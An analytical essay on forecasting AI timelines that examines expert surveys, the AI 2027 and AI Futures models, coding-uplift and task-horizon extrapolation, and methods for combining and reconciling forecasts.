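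The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before considering full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably makes people take the word "every" literally, while people who read "every task" without those earlier questions may think of typical tasks.

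Some respondents may also have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment". But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The mistake got through professional review, so busy researchers filling in a questionnaire could easily have made it too.

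So part of the gap probably comes from how people interpreted the questions, which wouldn't make their answers incoherent. But if they read both definitions literally, their answers can't both be right, and it isn't obvious which date to discard. Respondents also estimated how far their own area had come toward human level since they started working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But each person judged only one area, and full automation can't happen until the slowest area reaches human level.

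Adamczewski combines the two milestones and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the date for the other milestone. His combined figure corrects for that selective reporting, but a date halfway between two contradictory answers doesn't show which group was wrong.

### Eight-hour tasks by 2030, AGI by 2050

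The LEAP panel answered questions about both the near and the distant future in a single survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% task horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Even chance of an 80% task horizon of 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
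| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |

In the last row, 2050 is the experts' median only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore 40% (80% × 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if we interpolate between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. "AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early as a summary of what the experts think, though this is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

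The definition of AGI here is also demanding. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post is stricter in one way, because it requires the system to beat "top human performance". Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions a colleague who knows of at least five ways to define human-level AGI, so definitions should be checked before comparing the panel's 2050 with anyone else's date.

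These answers don't break any of the three rules. An AI that completes eight-hour software tasks four times out of five could exist for decades before one that outperforms strong professionals in every office job. The panel's expected growth rate for task horizons is the more interesting problem.

When the survey opened, the best 80% task horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, which they expected to take four years. They apparently expected as much progress in the rest of 2026 as in the four years after it. At the pace they predicted for 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

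A sudden slowdown is possible, but there is no apparent cause for one in the panel's published answers. Slower growth in compute wouldn't explain it, since OpenAI projects that compute will stay on trend until about 2028. The question's wording may account for some of the predicted slowdown, because forecasters could read "8 hours or more" as meaning tasks much longer than eight hours. Habit may also contribute. Sempere suggests that people who practise on short questions learn that things usually change more slowly than one expects, a good rule for the next month that may fail over a decade. AI moved faster than the panel expected, as it had on earlier benchmarks. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the panel's forecast for December.

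The case for the 2050 date is much better, partly because the AGI standard requires AI to master every office job. Suppose office work falls into 20 groups of occupations, and AI has a 90% chance of meeting the standard in each by 2040. If the groups are independent, the chance that it meets the standard in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If they all depend on the same advance, the chance is 90%. The actual chance is presumably in between, so a forecaster can expect AI to master almost any given office job by 2040 and still doubt that it will have mastered all of them.

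The other part is the work that benchmarks leave out, and the figures from inside Google and OpenAI suggest that AI is weaker at it. Suppose AGI needed a task horizon of 2,000 hours, a full working year. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the end of 2026, AI would reach that level in mid-2032. Someone who accepts that pace and still expects AGI in 2050 has to attribute the other 18 years to skills that the task horizon doesn't measure, high costs, or the time it takes half the panel to agree.

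The experts' other answers suggest that they distinguish AI's impact from AGI as defined here. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Their AGI answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If those figures can be compared, the experts gave about a 15% chance that AI will transform society without meeting the definition of AGI.

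The panel's AGI date is defensible, though anyone who accepts it should be able to name the slow steps. The forecast for 2030 is much harder to reconcile with the one for the end of 2026.

### Checking without waiting

Incoherence can be measured by how much money a forecaster would lose by betting on her own forecasts. Suppose the forecaster who gives SAR a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and AC a 20% chance is willing to bet at those odds. A trader can sell her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if SAR arrives by then, and buy from her a ticket for $20 that pays $100 if AC does. The trader starts $10 ahead. If SAR arrives, AC has arrived too, so the payouts cancel out. If only AC arrives, the trader collects another $100. If neither arrives, no one collects anything, so the forecaster loses at least $10 in every case.

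Daniel Paleka and co-authors used this idea to test AI forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their program generates logically related questions, collects a system's answers and calculates how much a trader could earn by exploiting the contradictions. Systems that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. That makes the test useful for questions about 2035, which can't be scored yet. However, a more capable language model may be better at both logic and forecasting, so training a system to be consistent won't necessarily make it equally accurate.

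Removing a contradiction guarantees some improvement. Suppose the forecaster changes both her probabilities to 25%. The table shows her total Brier score for the two questions, where lower is better.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | SAR 30%, AC 20% | Both 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Only AC arrives | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Both arrive | 1.130 | 1.125 |

The new forecast scores better in all three cases, and the forecaster needed no new information about AI to make it. But the gain is tiny in two of them. If both milestones are reached, her score is still terrible because her main mistake was thinking they were unlikely.

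She also can't use logic alone to decide what probability to give. Choosing 5% for both, or 90%, would have removed the contradiction too. Similarly, a survey respondent who discovers that he has given both 30% and 50% as the chance of HLMI within 20 years needs evidence about AI to decide what probability to give.

A simulation of AI progress passes most of these tests automatically. If AC comes before SAR in every simulated history, the share of histories with SAR by a given date can't exceed the share with AC. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee accuracy. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's report implied three months later. Sempere gives a simpler example, in which a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 0% every year is coherent, and will have a better record than one who says 2% until the disaster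 happens, which takes 50 years on average.

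## How do milestones link next year to the distant goal?

No benchmark measures TED-AI, so forecasters can't predict when it will arrive by extending a trend line. Many of them first forecast a nearer milestone, such as AC, and then estimate how long it will take to get from there to TED-AI. Readers can also check the nearer forecast years before the date predicted for TED-AI.

### A chain of conditional forecasts

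Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it does, she gives TED-AI a 70% chance by the end of 2030. If it doesn't, she gives 15%. Her overall forecast for TED-AI is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425

At the end of 2028, if she has learned nothing else that matters, she has to revise this number to 70% or 15%. Either way it changes by 27.5 points, which would look erratic on a chart. But she could have published the rule for this revision in 2026, and anyone could then apply it unchanged without her.

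The rule also constrains smaller revisions. If a strong new model raises her probability of AC to 60%, her forecast for TED-AI should rise by 5.5 points. If it rises by 20 points, she must have changed one of the conditional probabilities as well, and readers can ask her why.

A milestone is useful only if the two conditional probabilities are far apart. Learning whether AC arrived, two years before the deadline, reduces her uncertainty about TED-AI by an average of 31%, measured by p(1 − p). If the conditional probabilities were 45% and 40%, her overall forecast would still be 42.5%, but learning whether AC arrived would reduce her uncertainty by only 0.3%.

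The steps between milestones are rarely independent. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that if AC arrives early, AI must have needed less compute and fewer new ideas than expected, so the later steps will probably be quick too. Suppose AC is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027 or 2031, and TED-AI is equally likely to follow one or five years later. If the two are independent, TED-AI has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 75% chance by the end of 2032. If an early AC always comes with the short gap and a late AC with the long one, both chances are 50%. A forecaster who ignores this connection gives too little probability to the early dates and too much to the middle ones.

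### The two models behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) built two such chains for the scenario. Both aimed at a "superhuman coder", a stricter milestone than AC. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

The first model, called time-horizon extension, has five steps:

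1. Start from the best AI of March 2025, which had an 80% task horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Guess the task horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.
3. Choose a doubling time. Both used 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run rate and the faster recent one.
4. Decide whether the doublings speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would keep taking the same time, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the last ("super-exponential" growth) and 10% that each would take 10% more.
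5. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and allow for AI speeding up its own development.

Using only the first four steps, the three kinds of growth lead to these dates:

| Each doubling takes | 80% task horizon after one year | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 115 minutes | August 2027 | April 2028 |
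| The same time | 95 minutes | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more time | 84 minutes | Early 2031 | Early 2039 |

After a year, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than half a doubling, yet they reach Lifland's threshold eleven years apart. With super-exponential growth, the threshold hardly matters, because the task horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. Lifland's median from the full model was August 2027, earlier than most of these dates, partly because of the model's assumption that AI would help a lot with research.

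The second model, benchmarks and gaps, starts with RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic first forecast when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours on each task. Extending an S-shaped curve through past scores gave 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

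| Gap after RE-Bench (median, months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

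The sums are only a rough guide, because the medians of skewed distributions don't add up to the median of the total. They also aren't calendar months, because the model assumed that AI would speed up research as it crossed the gaps, so the later gaps would take less time.

The code for that assumption contained a bug. Suppose AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once it is a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the intended formula gives a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the bug moved the median date by about nine months. Someone had to read the code to find the error, because the model used the wrong factor mainly for later years and nothing that happened in 2025 could have exposed it.

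### titotal's critique

A blogger called titotal published a detailed critique of both models in 2025. One complaint was that forecasters can't use the data to choose between curves like those in the first table. With enough adjustable settings, a forecaster can fit a curve to METR's past measurements that predicts a superhuman coder in almost any year.

Another criticism was that the curves fit the past poorly, which is true of the constant-rate version. A doubling time of 4.5 months implies 16 doublings in the six years before March 2025, whereas METR's long-run figure for the 80% task horizon, 7.5 months, implies 9.6. The curve therefore makes the 2019 task horizon about 84 times shorter than METR's trend does. The super-exponential version fits much better, with 9.1 doublings, at least before the model adds any help from AI in research. But past data can't settle how quickly the doublings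 shorten, which is the number that matters most for the forecast. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last instead of 10%, the fit would be about as good, at 9.9 doublings, but the task horizon would become infinite eleven months later than it does with 10%.

titotal also called the super-exponential growth arbitrary. Neither the 45% chance nor the 10% reduction came from data, and Lifland agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary. He still thought some kind of super-exponential growth was plausible. Without it, he said, the rest of the model still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. His revised models gave roughly 25% to 40%.

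Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent a typical run of the model. They also conceded that one of their arguments for super-exponential growth, based on the gap between internal and public models, was wrong, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second model, since its forecasts conflicted with the trend in task horizons. At first Lifland didn't expect the critique to move his overall median much, but he later added that it might.

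The main question was whether a model should include effects that nobody had measured. titotal objected to including them. Lifland replied that leaving them out was also a guess, and probably a worse one, and he challenged critics to build something better. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but the output isn't independent evidence if the forecasters chose the inputs because they seemed reasonable. The original forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", according to a December 2025 disclaimer on it.

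### Can a task horizon become infinite?

Lifland argues that growth will be super-exponential because AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length. There will then be no length at which AI starts to fail, so its task horizon will be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. This argument doesn't depend on METR's data.

In the comments on the December 2025 model, AI Futures Project linked to a toy version of this argument. A person's performance after t hours is h₀ + ht, and the AI's is a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, so a₀ is larger than h₀, but it improves more slowly as the hours pass, so a is smaller than h. The person catches up after

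t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

Suppose an AI has a head start of 10 over a person, and then gains a per hour while the person gains 1. If a is 0.5, the person catches up after 20 hours. If a is 0.75, it takes 40 hours, and if a is 0.875, it takes 80. Each doubling of the catch-up time requires half as large an increase in a as the one before, and once a reaches 1, the person never catches up.

A physicist in the same discussion was unconvinced. He argued that any real machine is finite, and that chess programs that beat every human still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Someone who programs for a quarter of a 40-year career has only 10 years of programming time, he said, so an AI with a 10-year task horizon would already be superhuman. He thought even one month at an 80% success rate might be enough. The group replied that people's performance also levels off and that the toy model still works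 with curves that flatten. It added that a steady exponential with a lower threshold was a reasonable alternative, which its model allowed for.

The two views can be hard to tell apart by date alone. In the first table, super-exponential growth with a threshold of 10 years gives April 2028, and steady growth with a threshold of 1.5 months gives December 2028. They differ much more about what happens afterwards, because steady growth continues at the same pace while super-exponential growth speeds up.

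### From coding to research taste

The group replaced both chains with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model runs many simulations with different settings, and each simulation passes through three stages.

The first stage ends with AC. The model extrapolates task horizons against effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rather than time. The forecaster chooses the task horizon that AC needs, and the curve converts it into an amount of effective compute. The model then calculates when a company will have that much, given its spending, staff and help from AI. If compute grows more slowly after 2028, the model automatically predicts later dates for the milestones that follow, which a trend extrapolated against time would not do.

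The second stage, from AC to SAR, depends on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders can set up experiments very quickly, but the company still has limited compute to run them. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so doubling it is roughly like doubling the number of experiments.

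In the third stage AI does all the research, and progress towards TED-AI and superintelligence depends on two numbers. Raising software efficiency S tenfold takes β factors of ten in accumulated research, and it improves the AI's taste by M factors of ten. If taste is the only thing that changes, research accumulates at a rate proportional to S^M, and the total needed is proportional to S^β, which gives

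growth rate of S ∝ S^(M − β)

If M is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If M is larger by 0.2, for example, growth is four times as fast after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. If β is larger by 0.2, growth slows to a quarter of its original rate after the same gain. A small error in either number can therefore change the forecast gap between SAR and TED-AI from months to many years. Lifland's group estimates β from the history of AI progress, and M partly by asking researchers how much better the best people are than typical ones.

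This model's median date for full coding automation is three to five years later than that of the *AI 2027* models. The old models assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast from then on. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so the same AI achieves less each year. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI that could speed up today's research a million-fold would achieve almost nothing once algorithms were close to their limits.

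The new model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight, and doesn't require AI to automate all coding first or to acquire superhuman taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, but without milestones, readers have fewer chances to notice that the model is going wrong.

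### Moving the finishing line

The original task-horizon version needed a guess about how long a task horizon AC requires, and forecasters disagree widely about this. When the model came out, Kokotajlo's figure was three years and Lifland's was about 125 years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which would take two and a half years at the 5.5-month doubling time both then used.

AI Futures Project's April 2026 update lowered the requirement from three years to one. With a constant doubling time, this explains about six of the 18 months by which Kokotajlo's AC date moved. It may explain less if doublings get faster. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, as in the older model. Starting from the 80% task horizon of 1.5 hours that AI had reached by April 2026, it takes 28.7 months to reach three years of work and 26.6 to reach one, so the lower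 requirement saves only two months. On the same curve, cutting the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves almost eleven months. Together, the two changes explain 13 of the 18 months, and the rest would have to come from the other changes in the update.

How much the threshold matters depends on the shape of the curve. A forecaster who expects steady growth should put a lot of effort into deciding what AC requires, while one who expects strongly super-exponential growth should worry about whether the doublings really are getting shorter.

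### Coding uplift and revenue

The coding-uplift and revenue methods of August 2026 don't require guessing a task horizon, and the group prefers the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't change how fast engineers work, so the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, the part that AI adds.

For example, Kokotajlo set the current uplift at 2, the uplift at AC at 20, and the doubling time of AI's contribution (uplift minus one) at 5 months. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. In the full model, the uplift at AC is nearer 32, which would delay this date by only three and a half months. If revenue grows by a factor of five to seven a year, as the group assumes, a tenfold change in the revenue threshold would move the revenue-based date by 14 to 17 months.

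But uplift shifts much of the uncertainty from the end of the chain to the beginning. With everything else unchanged, these are the dates for different estimates of the current uplift:

| Current uplift | Source | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour as a whole | August 2028 |
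| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

A range of two and a half years is still large, but researchers can in principle measure today's uplift, while nobody can observe what AC will require until it arrives. Measuring uplift is getting harder in practice, because by 2026 hardly any programmers wanted to give up AI. METR's low figure probably understates the benefit, since programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

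The evidence on how fast uplift grows is also weak. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo uses a longer doubling time of 5 months, partly because this jump may have been unusually large.

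The revenue method assumes that a company's revenue rises exponentially with its ECI score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster must then guess how much the leading company will earn when it reaches AC. Revenue is easy to observe and shows whether customers find AI useful. But it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers, so it could stop growing while AI kept getting better at coding, or grow quickly without any improvement in coding.

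### Milestones that mislead

AI can pass a milestone without coming as close to the goal as everyone expected. Researchers assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess, until chess programs won by searching through moves. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was new, argues that people discover some problems only while solving them. Engineers learned only after putting self-driving cars on real streets that pranksters would disable them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and that one would drive into wet concrete.

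A critic in *comments on ai 2027* objects to the benchmarks-and-gaps model, arguing that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps after AI crosses the first ones. *comments on ai 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but accepts chess as a warning.

RE-Bench has a similar weakness because it gives agents a scoring function that they can consult at any time. Agents used it 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it 3.4 times. A high score may therefore show how well AI works when it can check every attempt, which real research seldom allows. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly finds that AI can often complete enormous programming tasks if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Even on these tasks, it estimates that the task horizon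 at 90% reliability is hours or days, not months.

Forecasters can allow for gaps they haven't discovered yet. Lifland added 5.5 months for "anything they hadn't thought of", which was 13% of his total, and FutureSearch added 14.7 months, which was 20% of its total. If past milestones have usually turned out to mean less than people hoped, a forecaster should also lower her conditional probabilities in advance. Suppose she gives TED-AI a 70% chance by 2030 if AC arrives by 2028, but expects to find AC disappointing when it arrives and lower her forecast to 50%. Her conditional forecast should then be 50% today, because otherwise readers can predict her next revision.

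Milestones can also make the goal look too far away. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do a little, but that for other tasks forecasters should estimate how hard the task is, using the human brain as a guide. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's could take between 10³⁰ operations, roughly what AI developers may have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, with each factor of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of those 15 factors, which gives a 20% chance of finding them by then, and he halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong. He then argues that the true chance is considerably higher, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.

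This method avoids misleading milestones, but it gives readers very little to check along the way. AI could gain or fail to gain almost any ability next year, and the calculation would change only to reflect how much compute developers had used.

A better remedy is to choose milestones that measure the bottleneck. If engineers' time limits research, measuring how much AI speeds engineers up is more informative than another coding benchmark. Once AI writes code almost instantly, choosing the right experiments becomes the bottleneck, and that measure stops being useful. P-Zero Research has begun testing this skill, known as research taste. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matches human experts, but the tasks had checkable answers, so the test may share RE-Bench's weakness. Halstead suspects the next constraint will be whether companies can trust their AI's answers. If trustworthiness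 improves more slowly than technical skill, coding uplift will grow more slowly than its recent trend implies.

The last link, from SAR to TED-AI, is the hardest to measure. A forecaster has to infer from an AI's skill at AI research how good it will be at law, medicine and every other kind of expert thinking. The group calls its own conversion from SAR to TED-AI very rough.

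## Can combining forecasts serve every horizon?

A forecaster who can't decide between two models of AI progress can average them. If one does better over months and the other over years, she can vary the weights with how far ahead she is forecasting, giving more weight to the first for next year and to the second for the 2030s. Varying the weights works well for forecasts of a level, such as the task horizon in four years, but it can produce contradictory probabilities for the date of a milestone such as AC.

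### Why averages do well

Suppose two forecasters predict that the hypothetical AI index will stand at 140 and 160 at the end of 2030, and the index turns out to be 152. Their squared errors are 144 and 64, or 104 on average. The average forecast, 150, has a squared error of 4. The difference, 100, is the variance of the two forecasts. The scatter of one forecaster's successive forecasts adds to her average squared error in the same way.

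So unless the forecasters all agree, averaging their forecasts beats picking one at random, though it doesn't always beat the best one. If the index had reached 170, both forecasts would have been too low, and the forecast of 160 would have been closer than the average.

Averaging forecasts reduces error only to the extent that the forecasters' errors differ. If each forecast has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of N forecasts has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. Averaging ten forecasts therefore reduces the variance to 0.1 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.82 if the correlation is 0.8, and adding more forecasts with that correlation can't bring it below 0.8. People who forecast AI look at the same METR charts and read each other's posts, so their errors may be so correlated that averaging a hundred of their forecasts is little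 more accurate than using one.

Combining forecasts also helps because models adapt to structural breaks at different speeds, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research. Averaging forecasts from a model fitted to recent AI progress and one fitted to the whole record hedges against mistaking a one-off jump for a lasting acceleration, or the reverse.

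### Weights that depend on distance

Bates and Granger, in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in 2001), argued that people who pick the better of two forecasts and discard the other usually throw away useful information. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the result could have a lower squared error than either set. If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors s₁ and s₂, with correlation ρ, the weight on the first that minimises the squared error is

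w = (s₂² − ρ s₁ s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂)

If the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, the weight on the first is s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their typical errors, so a forecast with half the other's typical error gets four times the weight.

The best weight for each model depends on how far ahead we forecast, because the models' errors grow at different rates. This example combines a model that extends the recent trend in task horizons with a slower model based on the long-run trend. It measures errors in doublings and assumes they are uncorrelated.

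| | Six months ahead | Four years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, recent-trend model | 0.5 | 6 |
| Typical error, slow model | 1 | 3 |
| Best weight on recent-trend model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Error with the best weight | 0.45 | 2.68 |
| Error with equal weights | 0.56 | 3.35 |
| Error with 0.8 at both distances | 0.45 | 4.84 |

The combination with changing weights is more accurate than either model alone at both six months and four years. But that depends heavily on the two models' errors being uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the recent-trend model is 1 at six months and 0 at four years, so the forecaster would do just as well by switching from one model to the other.

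### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The formula uses each model's typical error, which the forecaster has to estimate from past forecasts. Suppose two models are equally accurate, with uncorrelated errors, and she sets the weights using four past results for each. The estimated weights will usually differ from one half, which makes her squared error 20% higher on average than equal weights would. If one model's typical error were 25% larger than the other's, even perfect weights would reduce the squared error by only 5% compared with equal weights.

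This helps explain why simple averages often beat carefully estimated weights, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* examined forecasts of US national output from four well-known forecasters and found the estimated weights so unstable that combinations often did no better than a simple average. But Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a different paper called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average.

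For AI, the weights are hardest to estimate for forecasts years ahead, because METR's record is too short and a forecaster has to judge how far each model will miss. But the weights needn't be precise. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy means much. In the example, moving halfway from equal weights to the best ones, to 0.65 at six months and 0.35 at four years, gets most of the available improvement, with errors of 0.48 and 2.87 doublings.

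A combined forecast with equal weights can still be wrong in a particular year, as Todd found when he predicted AI progress halfway between the old rate and the new one.

### An impossible forecast

Now suppose the forecaster wants the date of a milestone, such as AC, and uses the same weights. Model A, based on the recent trend, gives AC a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2032. Model B, the slow one, gives 10% and 25%. With a weight of 0.8 on A for the near date and 0.2 for the far one, she gets

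by 2028: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

by 2032: 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%

AC can't be less likely to arrive by 2032 than by 2028. Both models are coherent and the weights are sensible, but together they imply a −15% chance that AC arrives between 2029 and 2032.

The contradiction appears when the weight changes too fast. Each model's forecast rises by 15 points between the two dates, and the two forecasts for 2028 are 50 points apart. Every 0.1 of weight moved from A to B lowers the combined forecast by 5 points, so moving more than 0.3 outweighs the 15-point rise and makes the combined forecast fall. The weight on A could drop from 0.8 to 0.5, but no further, without causing this.

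Changing the weights with the horizon causes fewer problems when the forecasts are of a level. If the fast model predicts 4.1 doublings a year and the slow one 1.9, the combined forecast is a gain of 1.8 doublings after six months and 9.4 after four years. This implies that growth slows between those two points, which is possible.

Bates and Granger's weights minimise the squared error of a numerical forecast. But when a forecaster averages probabilities because she doesn't know which model is right, her weight on model A is the chance that A is right, and that chance is the same for 2028 and 2032.

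### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to give each model a single weight and apply it to that model's whole distribution over dates, because a weighted average of coherent distributions is always coherent.

Whoever combines the forecasts has to average complete forecasts, though, not the individual steps. Suppose a fast forecaster gives AC an 80% chance by 2028 and TED-AI a 75% chance by 2030 if AC arrives, while a slow one gives 20% and 25%. They then give both events together a 60% and a 5% chance, which average to 32.5%. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%, which is too low because the forecaster who expects AC soon also expects TED-AI to follow quickly.

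With a fixed weight, she can't favour model A in the near term and model B later. She can do that coherently by averaging the models' *arrival rates*, meaning the chance that AC arrives in a period if it hasn't arrived before. Model A gives a 40% chance that AC hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 and a 15% chance that it arrives in 2029–2032, so its rate for that period is 15/40, or 37.5%. Model B's rate is 15/90, or 16.7%. With a weight of 0.2 on A, the combined rate is 20.8%. Her combined forecast has a 50% chance that AC hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, so this rate adds about 10 points, giving 60% by 2032. She can also split the period into years and choose a new weight for each, and the cumulative chance of arrival will never fall.

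The fixed-weight average already does something similar. If AC hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that is evidence against A, and Bayes' rule lowers A's weight from 0.8 to 0.64. The combined arrival rate for the next four years is then 30%. A forecaster who gives A a weight of 0.2 instead needs another reason to distrust A's later rates, such as an expected slowdown in compute.

A third approach is to adjust both contradictory answers until they are consistent, which forecasters call *reconciliation*. If she trusts both answers equally, the smallest adjustment is to set the probability for each date to 42.5%. But that implies no chance of AC arriving between 2029 and 2032, although both models put that chance at 15%.

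| Method | By 2028 | By 2032 | Between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 50% | 35% | −15% |
| Fixed weight of 0.8 | 50% | 65% | 15% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Fixed weight of 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Averaged arrival rates (0.8, then 0.2) | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Smallest adjustment | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

No repair gives both 50% by 2028 and 35% by 2032, however little the forecaster trusts model A's long-range forecasts. Averaging arrival rates is the best choice if she has a specific reason to trust the models differently at different dates, and a fixed weight is better if she doesn't know which model is right.

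### Making months add up to years

Reconciliation works much better on quantities that add up, such as sales or gains in capability. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015) developed a method for organisations whose short-term and long-term forecasts disagree. They add up a monthly series into quarters, years and other periods, and forecast each series separately. Then they adjust the forecasts as little as possible, changing the less reliable ones more, so that the months add up to the quarters and the quarters to the year.

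Suppose one AI model predicts one doubling in each of the next four quarters, and another predicts two doublings for the whole year. The simplest version of the method assumes that error variance is proportional to the length of the period, so the annual forecast has four times the variance of a quarterly one. Making the quarters add up to the year with the smallest weighted adjustment then gives 0.75 doublings a quarter and three for the year.

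The table shows how much the error changed compared with forecasting each period separately. The real data are the monthly series from the M3 competition, forecast with exponential smoothing. In the simulation, Athanasopoulos and colleagues used a model that could capture the trend in annual data but not in monthly data, and forecast ten years ahead from 40 years of data.

| Data | Forecast | Adding up monthly forecasts | Reconciling all periods |
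|---|---|---|---|
| 1,428 real series | Annual | −19.6% | −25.1% |
| | Quarterly | +2.4% | −2.8% |
| | Monthly | 0 | −3.9% |
| Simulated series | Annual | +150.4% | −1.8% |
| | Monthly | 0 | −17.0% |

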